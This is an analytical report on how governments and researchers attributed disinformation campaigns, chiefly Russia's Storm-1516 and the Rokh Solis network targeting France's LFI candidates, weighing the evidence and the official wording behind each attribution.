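In 45 of the 77 operations, the video first appeared on a throwaway account that the operators had opened or bought. Some of these accounts had a backstory. "Jules Vincent", an invented freelance journalist, posted about ecology for twelve days before releasing a video claiming that Zelensky planned to bury toxic waste in Ukraine. In at least 18 other cases, the story first appeared on CopyCop, a network of more than 290 fake news sites and associated accounts administered by John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia. Its operators fill the sites with press articles reworded by AI tools.

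In at least half of the operations, the video was then laundered through an article in a news outlet abroad, most often in Africa or the Middle East. A false story about the German foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, appeared on a YouTube account on 29 July 2024 and in a Nigerian newspaper the next day. From 31 July, other accounts repeated the story and cited the newspaper. The news site The South African admitted that an intermediary had paid it about €620 to publish another story.

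CopyCop's sites repeated the story, sometimes more than a hundred of them at once, and pro-Russian influencers shared it. The owner of one American account admitted receiving $100 to post a video of Haitians supposedly voting illegally. The money came from Simeon Boikov, an Australian who had taken refuge in the Russian consulate in Sydney. Russian embassies and state media often picked up the stories last.

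One Storm-1516 story claimed that Zelensky and his circle had bought yachts worth $75 million. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that JD Vance, then a senator and now the US vice-president, repeated the claim when he explained why he opposed further aid to Ukraine. This shows how far the story spread, but it may not have influenced his opinion.

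### One method in many elections

VIGINUM counted at least 20 operations aimed at elections, at least 12 of them at the 2024 American presidential election. Before the French parliamentary election that summer, CopyCop's operators copied the website of President Macron's coalition and offered voters a €100 "Macron bonus" for their support. Between 19 November 2024 and 5 January 2025, after Germany's governing coalition had collapsed, they registered more than 100 domain names aimed at Germany. The first three German stories accused Robert Habeck, the Green candidate, of offences including the sexual assault of a minor. In February the operators targeted the conservative candidate, Friedrich Merz, and claimed that the far-right AfD was missing from ballot papers.

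Researchers have since reported the same pattern elsewhere. Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)* describes fake journalists, real influencers and fan accounts for figures such as Ivanka Trump spreading stories against Moldova's governing party before the country's 2025 election. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examines 45 campaigns against Armenia since spring 2025.

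The grounds for treating these stories as one information manipulation set are their sequence and several details that are hard to explain by chance. Any one story, taken alone, could be the work of a lone hoaxer. Three YouTube accounts that launched unrelated stories on 17, 23 and 27 September 2023 had all been created on the same day a year earlier, which suggests that the operators bought them from one supplier. The same French-speaking man appears in videos for three operations. CopyCop's operators also registered at least seven domain names to support a single story each, including one for a hotel in Courchevel that Zelensky had supposedly bought. They would have had no reason to build a website for the hotel if they were only reposting videos they liked.

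These links connect the operations to one another and to the people who did the work, but they don't show who commissioned it. Each payment leads back only one step, to an intermediary in the South African case and to Boikov in the American one. Several groups also share resources. VIGINUM reports that various parts of Russia's influence apparatus now use CopyCop, and that accounts belonging to Prigozhin's Project Lakhta launched two Storm-1516 stories and amplified others. It thinks personal or organisational ties may explain this.

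### Dougan, a Moscow think tank and the US Treasury

Microsoft's analysts coined the name Storm-1516. The company uses "Storm" and a number as a provisional label for a group whose identity it has not yet settled. In March 2025 it renamed this group Neva Flood, "Flood" being its word for influence operations. Neither name identifies an operator, but according to Büyükkaya, a threat analyst, Microsoft's researchers thought the likely operator was the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Prigozhin had created.

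Other investigators also identified Dougan, a former Marine and Florida deputy sheriff who moved to Russia in 2016. Researchers at Clemson University found that DCWeekly, which posed as a Washington news site, ran from Moscow on an internet address belonging to him, according to NewsGuard's *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario*. This is better evidence than most shared hosting, because a private person's connection usually serves only their household.

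In October 2024 the Washington Post reported that Russian documents showed an officer of Russian military intelligence (the GRU) funding Dougan (reprinted in Sun Journal). A European intelligence service had obtained the documents, more than 150 according to Bangor Daily News (2024), and the Post reviewed them. Dougan had long claimed to work independently of the Russian government.

On 31 December 2024 the U.S. Treasury imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation founded by the nationalist philosopher Aleksandr Dugin, and on its director, Valery Korovin. The Treasury stated that the centre directed and subsidised deepfakes about candidates in the American election, and that its staff worked directly with a GRU unit responsible for sabotage and political interference. It added that a GRU officer affiliated with the centre had given Korovin orders since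 at least 2024.

The Treasury presented these claims as fact, without a confidence level, and published no payment record or message to support them. The Federal Register notice lists Korovin's date of birth, tax number and link to the centre. Banks need these details to block the right person's property, but they do not show whether he commissioned a video.

### VIGINUM's choice of words

VIGINUM's report of May 2025 is the most open of the official documents. It lists all 77 operations and the domain names and accounts involved, and links to archived copies of many posts, so outsiders can repeat much of the work. It also grades each step in the attribution to the Russian state separately.

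VIGINUM has high confidence that CopyCop's operators registered the fake Macron site, and says Microsoft and the security company Recorded Future had reached the same conclusion. It describes Dougan's involvement through CopyCop as proven. For the centre and Korovin, it claims only "proximity" to Dugin's circle, and it uses the same word for the people and bodies around Prigozhin. In its heading on the last step, it describes Storm-1516 as "potentially" coordinated by a Russian intelligence service.

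In its summary, VIGINUM is just as careful about Yury Khoroshenky, whom press reports had accused of financing and coordinating the operation. It calls him a "potential officer" of GRU Unit 29155 and attributes the accusation to others. VIGINUM had some further information about him, but evidently not enough to drop the qualification. It could still conclude that Storm-1516 met the legal criteria for foreign digital interference, which don't require a named actor.

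The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), a statement of 6 May, goes further than VIGINUM in one place. It calls Storm-1516 a group "created by Russia as part of its information war", which VIGINUM had not established. The ministry was making a diplomatic protest, which has to be addressed to a state. The timing also suited a change of policy. *Dénoncer publiquement la Russie* (Jalabert, Van Puyvelde and Maguire, 2025) explains that France had usually declined to blame foreign governments in public, even when the evidence pointed clearly to Moscow. A week after the report appeared, Macron announced that France would systematically attribute hostile acts against it.

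### Germany blames Russia

The German investigative newsroom CORRECTIV exposed the campaign against the federal election in January 2025, a month before the vote. The government did not respond formally until 12 December, when foreign ministry spokesman Martin Giese said it could now "state definitively" that Russia had acted through Storm-1516 (Euronews, 2025). He said Russia had tried to influence the election and destabilise the country's internal affairs. The ministry also summoned the Russian ambassador.

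At the same briefing, Giese also blamed the hacking group Fancy Bear and, behind it, the GRU for a cyberattack on Germany's air traffic control authority in August 2024. Reports differ on whether he also tied the GRU to Storm-1516. DW reported that he named the GRU for the cyberattack and "Russia" for Storm-1516. Insurance Journal's *Germany Summons Russian Envoy Over Surge in Cyberattacks* (2025) says he claimed clear evidence of GRU involvement in both. The difference matters because naming the GRU would identify the campaign's sponsor far more precisely than naming the country.

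The German government based its findings on intelligence analysis and a national attribution procedure, according to Ukrinform's *German MFA summons Russian ambassador over national security threat*. It published its conclusion but not the analysis, and Giese stated that conclusion with more certainty than VIGINUM had seven months earlier. Outsiders could not tell whether German intelligence had learned more in the meantime or the two governments simply express certainty differently.

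Ambassador Sergey Nechayev "categorically rejected" the accusations, according to the Russian state news agency TASS (2025). Germany announced countermeasures with its European partners, and three days later the EU sanctioned Dougan. The EU's stated reason was that he received Russian support and instructions to influence elections, according to Faktenfackel's *CORRECTIV* (2026).

Russia gave Dougan a state medal the same month, ostensibly for his part in the "information war", according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*. On Healey's scale of state responsibility, the medal is good evidence that Russia encouraged his work, but it doesn't prove that anyone in government gave him orders.

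| Who, and when | Blamed | Made public | Kept back |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Treasury, 31 December 2024 | The Moscow centre, Korovin and an unnamed GRU officer | Allegations and identifying details | The evidence behind them |
| VIGINUM, May 2025 | Dougan; with less certainty, the centre and the GRU | Operations, domain names, accounts, archived posts | Little that it relied on, since it works from public sources |
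| German government, 12 December 2025 | Russia | A spokesman's statement | The intelligence analysis |
| EU, 15 December 2025 | Dougan, among others | A short statement of reasons | The file behind the listing |

### How far the attributions depend on one another

Four official bodies and several research groups have attributed the videos to Russia, but how much their agreement strengthens the case depends on which step of the attribution is in question.

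The evidence connecting the fake sites to Dougan comes largely from domain and hosting records, which Clemson, VIGINUM and private security companies examined separately. The investigators also read one another's work, but that hardly matters here because anyone can look up many of the same records.

Until November 2026, the public case linking Storm-1516 to the GRU rested on documents seen by the Washington Post and on statements by governments. VIGINUM notes that the US Treasury's announcement seems to corroborate the Post's report that the GRU had helped to obtain a server for generating text and deepfakes. But the Post's documents came from a European intelligence service, and such services often share material with Washington. If the Treasury relied on the same documents, the two accounts are one piece of evidence. VIGINUM also acknowledges that its findings draw partly on what others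 had already made public. Germany cited its own intelligence services but did not indicate whether allies had supplied any of the information.

Later reports rely on these conclusions. Büyükkaya attributed a fabricated drug allegation from May 2025 to Storm-1516 partly because accounts on VIGINUM's list had spread it. The method is sensible, but any mistake in the list would carry over into the attribution. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes the operation as "publicly attributed" to Russian military intelligence (the GRU), which is accurate but adds no new evidence about the GRU.

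Ukrainian intelligence has made the most specific claims. It believes that Unit 29155 paid for the group's servers and AI tools and that Khoroshenky coordinates the group's work, according to Meduza's summary of a Bloomberg investigation published in April 2026. Ukraine has unusually good reasons to collect intelligence on Russian operations, and also has an interest in publicising them.

### The files from Dougan's computers

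In November 2026 hackers published data from Dougan's devices, which two newsrooms had already seen. *Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront* (Bernhard, 2026) describes a reconstructed desktop with chats, emails, documents, photographs and browser data, and a simulation of the program Dougan wrote to mass-produce articles with AI. The source insisted on anonymity and warned that the data was incomplete. CORRECTIV checked samples, compared them with other data where it could, and found a person who confirmed sending Dougan one of the emails.

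These checks make a wholesale forgery unlikely, but someone could still have removed or altered individual files, because the hackers chose what to release and nobody outside their group has the original devices.

The files strengthen the weakest part of VIGINUM's case. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation “Storm-1516”* (Hock, 2026) reports that they confirm the Center for Geopolitical Expertise financed Dougan's activity. In 2022 and 2023 Khoroshenky, whom Hock calls Khoroshevsky, regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running his fake websites. This traces the sites' funding in those years at least as far as the centre.

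The payments also establish the GRU as sponsor only if Khoroshenky was one of its officers. Hock relies on earlier press reports for the claim that he belonged to Unit 29155. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), an article for the Russian exile outlet The Insider, states as fact that he was a GRU officer working under cover as the centre's deputy director. If that identification is wrong, the payments show only that a nationalist think tank funded a propagandist. The invoices don't confirm the identification, but it is probably right, since the Treasury had also described a GRU officer attached to the same centre, though perhaps not independently.

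The dates also limit what this evidence can prove. On 19 May 2022 Khoroshenky asked Dougan to post two links about supposed American biological laboratories, and Dougan did so at once. This is the clearest published example of an instruction, and it came fifteen months before the first known Storm-1516 operation. The payment records for 2022 and 2023 also predate the stories about Harris, Habeck and Merz. They prove a working relationship that could easily have led to the later operations, but not who ordered any particular video.

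According to Lyndell, Dougan sent the Washington Post article to his friends with evident pride and became convinced that one of them had leaked the information. He would have had little reason to look for a leaker if the newspaper had invented his ties to the GRU. Lyndell also found that Dougan was short of money and complained about his low earnings and Russian internet censorship. This is hard to reconcile with the image of a lavishly funded mastermind, but it fits a contractor whose clients no longer need him much.

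The centre and the GRU may not be the only sponsors. Two European intelligence officials told Bloomberg that Sergei Kiriyenko of the Presidential Administration directs Russia's information war against the West. In *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, gnidaproject interprets another set of leaked files, from the company behind Doppelganger, as evidence that the administration coordinated with Storm-1516 and possibly with the GRU. If that is right, one part of the Russian state may have paid for the operation while another helped direct it, and governments that name only the GRU would be omitting the more senior body.

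## France, 2026: the Rokh Solis network and its unknown sponsor

Marc-Antoine Brillant, the head of VIGINUM, told deputies at a closed hearing on 28 April 2026 that the agency can link a new fake video to Storm-1516, which it knows well, in about six hours, but that the same work can take two and a half months for a network it has never seen before. *Compte rendu n° 58* (2026) is the record of the hearing, later published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. At the time, his staff were working on an unfamiliar network that they had detected in March, before the municipal elections of 15 and 22 March. It targeted candidates of La France insoumise (LFI, or France Unbowed), a hard-left party that supports the Palestinian cause.

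VIGINUM named the network Rokh Solis and published a technical report on it on 11 June. The Social Science Research Council's *VIGINUM Technical Report* gives a short summary in English. The agency set out its evidence for each legal test for foreign digital interference separately, which shows that it was less certain about who paid for the fake websites than about the websites themselves.

### An agency that characterises campaigns

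The French government created VIGINUM in 2021. Nicolas Roche, who heads its parent body, the SGDSN, told the April hearing that VIGINUM is not an intelligence service and never will be. VIGINUM says its founding decree restricts it to public sources. The national data protection authority supervises it, and an ethics and science committee publishes opinions on its work. Early in 2026 the government dropped a rule limiting its data collection to platforms with more than five million monthly visitors, because some operations start on much smaller ones.

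Vie publique, a government information site, lists the four criteria that an operation must meet to count as foreign digital interference:

1. It could harm the fundamental interests of the nation.
2. Its content is manifestly inaccurate or misleading.
3. Its operators spread that content, or mean to, in a way that is artificial or automated, massive and deliberate.
4. A foreign state or a foreign non-state entity is directly or indirectly involved.

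None of the four criteria requires VIGINUM to show that any voter changed their mind, but they still exclude many cases. The Haut-commissariat à la stratégie et au plan's *Contre les ingérences, pour un nouveau bouclier démocratique, français et européen !* (2026), a paper by a government planning body, counts 259 cases of manipulation that VIGINUM had documented since 2021 and links 174 of them to foreign interference, so about a third did not qualify. The third criterion also excludes open propaganda. Roche gave the example of President Trump's supporters in the United States, who rarely hide because an account with 60 million followers does not need fake ones.

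Brillant explained that VIGINUM's job ends once it has characterised an operation, which means collecting and analysing clues and finding that the criteria apply. The clues don't prove who was responsible. Other services, including intelligence agencies, look for that proof, and ministers decide whether to accuse anyone publicly. In the case of Storm-1516, the French Foreign Ministry condemned Russian actors on the same day in May 2025 that VIGINUM published its report. VIGINUM did not identify a state behind Rokh Solis that the ministry could condemn.

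### Four operations in a local campaign

In January 2026 the government set up the RCPE, an election-protection network chaired by Roche. It brings together VIGINUM, the interior ministry, the broadcasting regulator, the commission that audits campaign accounts and several other bodies. Roche said it had borrowed principles from Canada, including starting early and telling the public. Every Friday it published a bulletin on the operations VIGINUM had detected, even when there were none. Canada had published nothing similar during its 2021 campaign.

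By April, Roche had counted "four or five" operations and said officials were still discussing how to count them. The final figure was four. Anne-Sophie Dhiver, VIGINUM's deputy head, described the four operations in an interview with Pédech (2026), in *Ingérences numériques étrangères*.

| Operation | What it did | What VIGINUM could say about its origin |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-1516 | Copied the campaign site of Pierre-Yves Bournazel, a candidate for mayor of Paris, to misrepresent his programme | A known pro-Russian set |
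| Matriochka, also called Storm-1679 | Made fake news reports in the style of BFM TV, RTL, Le Monde, NewsGuard and Euronews | A known pro-Russian set |
| Hydras Danbau | Ran more than 100 Facebook pages and 73 French-language sites with divisive content, some of it about candidates | A newly identified set |
| Rokh Solis | Smeared LFI and its candidates | A newly identified set with an actor in Israel |

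Roche told deputies that VIGINUM had traced one operation to a private company that seemed to be motivated by profit. He did not name the operation, but it was presumably Hydras Danbau, since he distinguished it from the attacks on LFI and the other two were Russian. Dhiver said that such operators earn money from automated advertising, from platform payments to popular creators, and by reselling accounts once they have an audience. These operators can meet all four criteria even if they do not care who wins.

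### A false accuser and a staged quarrel

The website blogdesophie.com posed as the blog of a former assistant to Sébastien Delogu, LFI's candidate in Marseille, and accused him of rape. Another site, delogupourpalestine.com, displayed a letter in which Delogu supposedly offered a calendar of photographs of himself, some nude, to raise money for Gaza. François Piquemal was the target in Toulouse. A Facebook page that had taken the name and logo of Enfance et Partage, a real child protection charity, claimed that he was under investigation for assaulting a minor when he was a teacher.

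VIGINUM cannot question witnesses, so it could not investigate the alleged rape, but it could show that the accuser was invented. The operators registered the website carrying the accusation on 9 February, the same day as the site for a fake guide for Muslim voters, and put both on the same server. A real victim writing under a pseudonym would have had no connection with the voters' guide. The case is weaker for the two Facebook pages about David Guiraud, the candidate in Roubaix. They mainly attacked his pro-Palestinian positions, which is ordinary politics, and VIGINUM included them because of who ran them.

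The voters' guide, lalternative2026.com, listed 108 left-wing candidates, most of them from LFI or supported by it, as sympathetic to a programme that included religious courts. The operators then praised the guide on pages in the name of Forsane Alizza, a radical Islamist group of about fifteen people active from 2010 to 2012, and warned against it in the name of an invented Catholic nationalist movement, Renaissance Catholique Nationale. VIGINUM thinks the aim was to attract attention to both sides and stir up argument about the place of Muslims in France.

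Some of the activity took place offline. VIGINUM located five places in Marseille where someone had put up leaflets with a code leading to the blog, and a TikTok video showed a man with the Catholic movement's flag outside the Sorbonne in Paris.

### One network, with high confidence

VIGINUM has high confidence that blogdesophie.com, lalternative2026.com, delogupourpalestine.com and the anti-Piquemal site piquemalzero.com belong to one system. The operators registered all four between 9 and 19 February and hid them behind Cloudflare, a service that stands between a website and its visitors and conceals the server's address. But the sites used WordPress, a common publishing program whose pingback function lets one site notify another that it has linked to it. Unless the owner has switched pingback off, the hidden server answers a pingback request directly, which reveals its address. Pingback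 requests showed that the sites shared the same server address.

A shared address proves little alone, and neither does the sites' common WordPress template, which many other sites use. The images are better evidence. One picture on the blog and eight on the voters' guide and the calendar site came from Canva, an online design tool, and carried the same author's name in their metadata, the hidden information stored with a file. The name may belong to a freelance designer with several clients rather than to anyone in the operation, but all three sites attacked the same party in the same fortnight, so they were probably made for the same client.

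For the criterion on distribution, VIGINUM mostly relied on timing.

| What VIGINUM observed | Number of accounts |
|---|---|
| Posted the same link to piquemalzero.com under a post by Piquemal, between 00:01 and 00:02 on 6 March | At least 21 |
| Followed the blog's X account and dated from 4 March | 403 of 416 |
| Commented on one video about Delogu at exactly 12:40 on 21 February | 9, out of 18 visible comments |
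| Joined the Facebook group "Militants de Droite" on 7 September 2025 | 23 of 39 |

Of the 403 followers, 401 had no followers of their own. By 8 March the X account had only 13 followers left, probably because the platform had suspended the rest. The audience was fake, but this doesn't show who paid for it, because anyone can buy followers for someone else's account. The Facebook groups are more informative. The 39 accounts shared posts against the LFI candidates in these groups in February, and many had joined five months earlier, so somebody had prepared the accounts in advance.

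A trial run also took place on 13 October 2025, when 39 accounts with Vietnamese-looking profiles posted links to a Forsane Alizza site within 14 minutes, under a post by Julien Odoul, a deputy from the far-right Rassemblement National. Eight of the accounts had reposted an item from a Facebook page called "AAA Number 2", which seems to have existed only for testing. It carried posts such as "react 1 30-10", which real people would have no obvious reason to share.

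VIGINUM says only that the four sites "potentially" had a single creator. The evidence is equally consistent with one client hiring several contractors.

### How much is a Hebrew file name worth?

The evidence for a foreign actor consists of several markers, and each would be easy to fake.

| Marker | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Hebrew characters in the names of image files on lalternative2026.com | Anyone can rename a file |
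| A Canva user with a Hebrew name, in the metadata of the Forsane Alizza site | Canva users choose their own names |
| A TikTok account of the Catholic movement located in Israel, according to an outside tool | The operators could have bought the account or disguised its location |
| Fake X accounts that reposted ELNET, a pro-Israeli organisation | Anyone can repost ELNET without its knowledge |
| Fake French profiles on Facebook that later took Israeli names and home towns | Facebook users fill in these details themselves |

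Several markers together are stronger evidence of an Israeli operator than one, because they are less likely to have all appeared by coincidence. They are less useful for ruling out someone who wanted to frame Israelis, since that person would have planted them all. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst starts with a 20% chance that the operator is in Israel, a 79% chance that the operator is elsewhere and has no wish to look Israeli, and a 1% chance that the operator is elsewhere and framing Israelis. The analyst also assumes that a careless Israeli operator would leave any given marker 50% of the time, that it would appear by accident 5% of the time, and that a forger would always plant it.

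| Explanation | Before any marker | After one marker | After three markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in Israel | 20% | 67% | 71% |
| Operator elsewhere, marker appeared by accident | 79% | 26% | Under 1% |
| Operator elsewhere, framing Israelis | 1% | 7% | 28% |

After three markers, accident is almost impossible, but the chance of a frame-up has risen from 1% to 28%. To rule out a frame-up, an investigator needs evidence that a forger would be unlikely to think of or could not easily produce.

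Some of VIGINUM's evidence seems unlikely to have been planted, because the markers were in places where few people look and a forger needs someone to find them. The Canva account with the Hebrew name was created on 14 September 2025, the day the operators registered the Forsane Alizza site, which links the account to the building of that site. From November 2024 to June 2025, the TikTok account posted dozens of English-language videos under slogans of pro-Israeli campaigners, such as #TheWestIsNext. The TikTok evidence is weaker than it looks, because the account changed its name in August 2025 and a new owner could have bought it then, along with its history and its Israeli location.

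The network also had apparent links to other countries. Some of its accounts claimed to be in Chicago, others looked Vietnamese, and an outside tool placed two more of its TikTok accounts in the United Kingdom. VIGINUM was right not to conclude that Americans or Vietnamese were behind the network, because the operators displayed those identities to the public. A file name is better evidence because the operators had no reason to expect readers to see it.

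VIGINUM concluded that a foreign actor was involved "at least indirectly". This cautious finding meets the criterion, which includes indirect involvement. It would still be met if the client were French and had hired a contractor in Israel.

### BlackCore

Reuters reported on 13 May that French officials suspected an obscure Israeli firm called BlackCore. According to Stargardter (2026), in *Paris prosecutors probe alleged foreign smear campaigns in local elections*, the firm's website described it as "an elite influence, cyber, and technology company" for an era of information warfare and offered its services to governments and political campaigns. VIGINUM found that BlackCore claimed to control some 1,600 fake personas on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and that it advertised infiltrating online communities as a method. The fake accounts in France had also infiltrated Facebook groups.

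VIGINUM connected BlackCore to the French campaign by two routes.

One line of evidence linking BlackCore to the campaign starts with shared servers. A section of BlackCore's website shared an address with two other domains, whose subdomains appeared to be control panels for managing fake personas and for finding Facebook groups on a given subject. One of those domains also shared a mail server with the site of a supposed Palestinian charity, and only three domains used that mail server. Fake accounts commented on the charity's posts on X, and they behaved like the accounts that had commented on the Facebook pages about Delogu, Piquemal and Guiraud. The links between servers are good evidence, but the final step relies on a resemblance between accounts on different platforms, and many sellers of fake engagement would produce similar comments.

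The other possible link to BlackCore involves Angola. VIGINUM found 48 Facebook accounts with Portuguese names that promoted the Angolan government. Two accounts from the French network had liked their posts, one of the 48 had previously used a French name, and several of the accounts had replied in French to official Angolan announcements. This suggests that the same people ran both groups. A page on BlackCore's website referred to training for the Angolan government in February 2026. But that government has also dealt with other Israeli influence firms, so this does not show that BlackCore ran the accounts.

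The two routes together make BlackCore a strong suspect. Some further links add almost nothing to the case. VIGINUM found that another Israeli company's site used the same four addresses as BlackCore's, but these belong to Wix, a website builder that hosts very many customers on the same few addresses. VIGINUM also followed a trail of companies, Instagram contacts and photographs from a cocktail party to a former senior Israeli cybersecurity official. This trail shows only that people in the same industry and city know one another. VIGINUM did not accuse the former official of any part in the campaign.

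The most confident wording is in a heading of the technical report, where VIGINUM called an Israeli company "probably" the source of the campaigns. In the text below it, VIGINUM said the surrounding web of companies prevented it from determining with sufficient confidence which firm was responsible and what exactly it did. Dhiver told Pédech that Rokh Solis "could" have features in common with BlackCore's activity.

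VIGINUM added that articles by Reuters, Libération and Haaretz had confirmed its identification of BlackCore as an Israeli influence firm. For Reuters at least, the confirmation is partly circular, because its reporting started from the suspicions of French officials. In an article carried by The Jerusalem Post, Reuters said it could not establish who was behind BlackCore or where it was based, and had found no trace of it in Israeli company records. VIGINUM also believes that BlackCore does not legally exist.

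BlackCore did not answer Reuters' messages, and took its website and LinkedIn page offline after the agency contacted it. That looks bad, although a firm that sells discretion might do the same whether or not it had worked in France. Investigators nearly lost some evidence as a result, since one page that VIGINUM relied on survives in an archive copy made on the day Reuters published its story. Stargardter's article two weeks later contains no comment from the Israeli government.

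### New York, Scotland and Togo

On the day the report came out, VIGINUM said it also suspected BlackCore of meddling in elections in New York City and Scotland and of operating in Angola and Togo (Reuters, *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes*, 2026). The evidence for these cases is uneven. In Scotland, VIGINUM counted at least 256 accounts that left about 1,400 comments between January and May 2026, mostly under posts by the first minister, John Swinney, and the Scottish National Party. In New York, it reported that a handful of the French network's accounts had joined local Facebook groups in October 2025, and that two had shared posts by Andrew Cuomo, a candidate for mayor. The New York activity could have been a campaign that left few traces, or an attempt to make the accounts look real before using them elsewhere.

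VIGINUM's evidence on Togo was mainly a TikTok account located in Israel, which had promoted an Israeli hospital in Togo, and a customer's reviews of freelancers. VIGINUM included all of these operations in Rokh Solis, partly because their methods were similar. This grouping is useful for spotting the next campaign, but it doesn't prove that BlackCore ran every operation.

### Harm without an audience

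According to VIGINUM, the campaign reached very few people. Posts on the fake charity page drew no reactions, and the agency found only five social media shares of the voters' guide, although the operators had paid a service to place an article about it on the Associated Press website and elsewhere. Dhiver said that none of the four operations had spread beyond its own network of sites and accounts. That may be slightly overstated for Rokh Solis, because the broadcaster Sud Radio posted about the voters' guide on X, and Le Monde described part of the campaign on 9 March, six days before the first round, which repeated the smear even as it exposed it.

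VIGINUM found the remaining criterion met despite the operation's low visibility, because the criterion concerns potential harm. The agency argued that the operators had deliberately tried to distort what citizens knew before a vote, and that this was by nature capable of harming the nation's fundamental interests. On that reading, almost any covert foreign operation against an election would qualify. The criterion therefore does little to separate serious operations from trivial ones, and in practice the classification depends mostly on the other three.

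Roche told deputies that his staff have neither the technical means nor the legal authority to judge whether an operation changed a result. They measure visibility with an indicator called the Vigiscore and leave the election judge to decide whether the vote was fair. He said their basic concern was to avoid "the Romanian situation", in which a judge feels driven to annul a presidential election. An official measure of reach made during the campaign would have been useful to the Romanian court in December 2024.

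### The argument over the delay

LFI said the government was slow because the trail led to Israel. At the April hearing, LFI deputy Arnaud Le Gall contrasted the treatment of his own three colleagues with that of the Paris candidate Bournazel, whose attackers the authorities had quickly identified as Russian. He argued that it is easier to name those responsible when they come from a country seen as hostile than from an ally. Roche replied that investigators already knew Storm-1516's infrastructure, whereas new infrastructure takes time to trace, and that open sources cannot always show who is behind a private company.

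Both may be partly right. Brillant's two and a half months, counted from early March, end in the second half of May, so an answer in April would have been early. But Roche had said in April that the overall report on the elections would appear in May, and it came out on 11 June with the technical report. By then the press had named BlackCore.

The weekly newspaper Le Canard enchaîné claimed that officials had redacted and shelved the report, while a fuller document went to the domestic and foreign intelligence services, according to Mediacités (2026). Piquemal put the accusation to the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, in parliament on 20 May and demanded that the government summon the Israeli ambassador. Another deputy interrupted the minister to ask where the report was, according to the Assemblée nationale record. Nuñez said that the government had been open about the case, and the same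 day he promised to release the full report, according to Reuters' *French prosecutors probing alleged foreign interference against hard-left candidates, minister says* (2026). In June, franceinfo's *Faux sites, accusations trompeuses contre des candidats* (2026) noted that LFI had been demanding the report for weeks.

A fuller document for the intelligence services would not in itself suggest a cover-up, because those services are supposed to take over where VIGINUM stops. The published report also names companies and individuals, and is detailed enough to embarrass an ally. The arrangement is still weak because Roche chairs the election network while serving the government, which appoints him. He told deputies that the 2027 presidential election might call for a more independent body. As long as the government controls the date of publication, a party it dislikes has some reason to be suspicious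 of any delay.

Exposing the operation quickly also had a drawback. Roche said that investigators may be able to trace an operation to its source if they let it run, but that exposing it stops it and loses the trail. After Le Monde's article, the operators quickly deleted most of the fake personas at the centre of the network. VIGINUM then had to limit its detailed analysis of the Facebook comments to three pages and leave out those about Guiraud.

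### What prosecutors can still find

Delogu filed a criminal complaint in Marseille on 18 May, according to his written question to the interior minister, *Opération d'ingérence étrangère dans les élections municipales*. Stargardter reports that Paris prosecutors announced their own investigation on 27 May, which includes elements of existing ones in Marseille and Toulouse. Their section for military affairs and national security leads it, with a specialised cyber police force. The Ministère de la Justice (2026) had asked in a January 2026 circular for specialised, centralised handling of foreign interference cases. The suspected offences include foreign espionage, election fraud through false news, and online advocacy of terrorism.

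The prosecutors use a narrower definition than VIGINUM. They said that foreign interference in French criminal law means action by a foreign state, and that nobody had reported any suspicion of that. If a foreign company or private individuals abroad ordered the smears, they would not be guilty of foreign interference, but might be guilty of another offence. VIGINUM can therefore classify a campaign as foreign interference when a court would not, and both can be right under their own definitions.

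French electoral law lets a judge order urgent measures against false information only in national elections, so candidates had no quick remedy during the campaign. Roche has suggested extending this power to other elections.

VIGINUM wrote that it had nothing to establish the identity or origin of whoever might have hired the company. That leaves open a client in Israel, France or anywhere else. The content suggests someone hostile to LFI, but that describes many people in several countries. According to Mediacités, Le Canard enchaîné called the firm close to Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. VIGINUM reported no evidence of that, and the firm's political ties would not show who its client was.

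Prosecutors have better leads than an agency confined to public pages. The companies that sold the domain names, article placement and online advertisements have payment records. The people who put up leaflets in Marseille and posed with a flag in Paris may be in France, where the police can question them, though they may know only the person who hired them. Beyond that, the trail probably leads to Israel, and French investigators would need the Israeli authorities to help.

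## The 2026 United States midterms: who named Russia, and on what evidence

A fake video appeared two weeks before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Researchers at private firms, a university and a think tank took about a day to connect it to Storm-1516, the Russian operation that had faked an accusation against Tim Walz in 2024. By comparison, French officials took three months to publish what they knew about Rokh Solis, a network they had never seen before. Federal agencies had publicly blamed Russia for similar videos in 2024, but in 2026 the nearest thing to an official statement came from two Democratic members of Congress, who described a classified report they could not share.

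### An accuser who had made no accusation

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting opened in Texas, an X account in the name of Zyon Lewis posted two videos of a man speaking to the camera. He claimed that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, had sexually assaulted him in 2012, when Talarico was his teacher. Some of the background was accurate. Talarico taught English at Rhodes Middle School in San Antonio from 2011 to 2013, and a real Zyon Lewis had been in his class.

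According to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), a fact-check published on 21 October, Lewis said by telephone that he was not the man in the video, which he called "very bad AI". He said Talarico was a great teacher who had never behaved improperly towards him. He guessed that someone had taken pictures and posts from his Facebook page, and the X account's name is almost identical to his Facebook user name.

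Lead Stories also ran both videos through a commercial detector, which rated them 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. The fact-checkers noticed that the lips did not quite match the sound and that the man's body barely moved. Lewis's denial is far better evidence than either score, because he knows whether he recorded a video and what his teacher did. Neither the denial nor the scores could show who made the fake.

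X encodes the posting time in each post's ID number, which puts this post at about 10:10 a.m. in San Antonio. Lead Stories saved a copy shortly before noon the next day, so the post apparently stayed up for more than 25 hours before X suspended the account. Copies remained online after the suspension, and on 27 October the Associated Press could still find some with hundreds of shares, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026).

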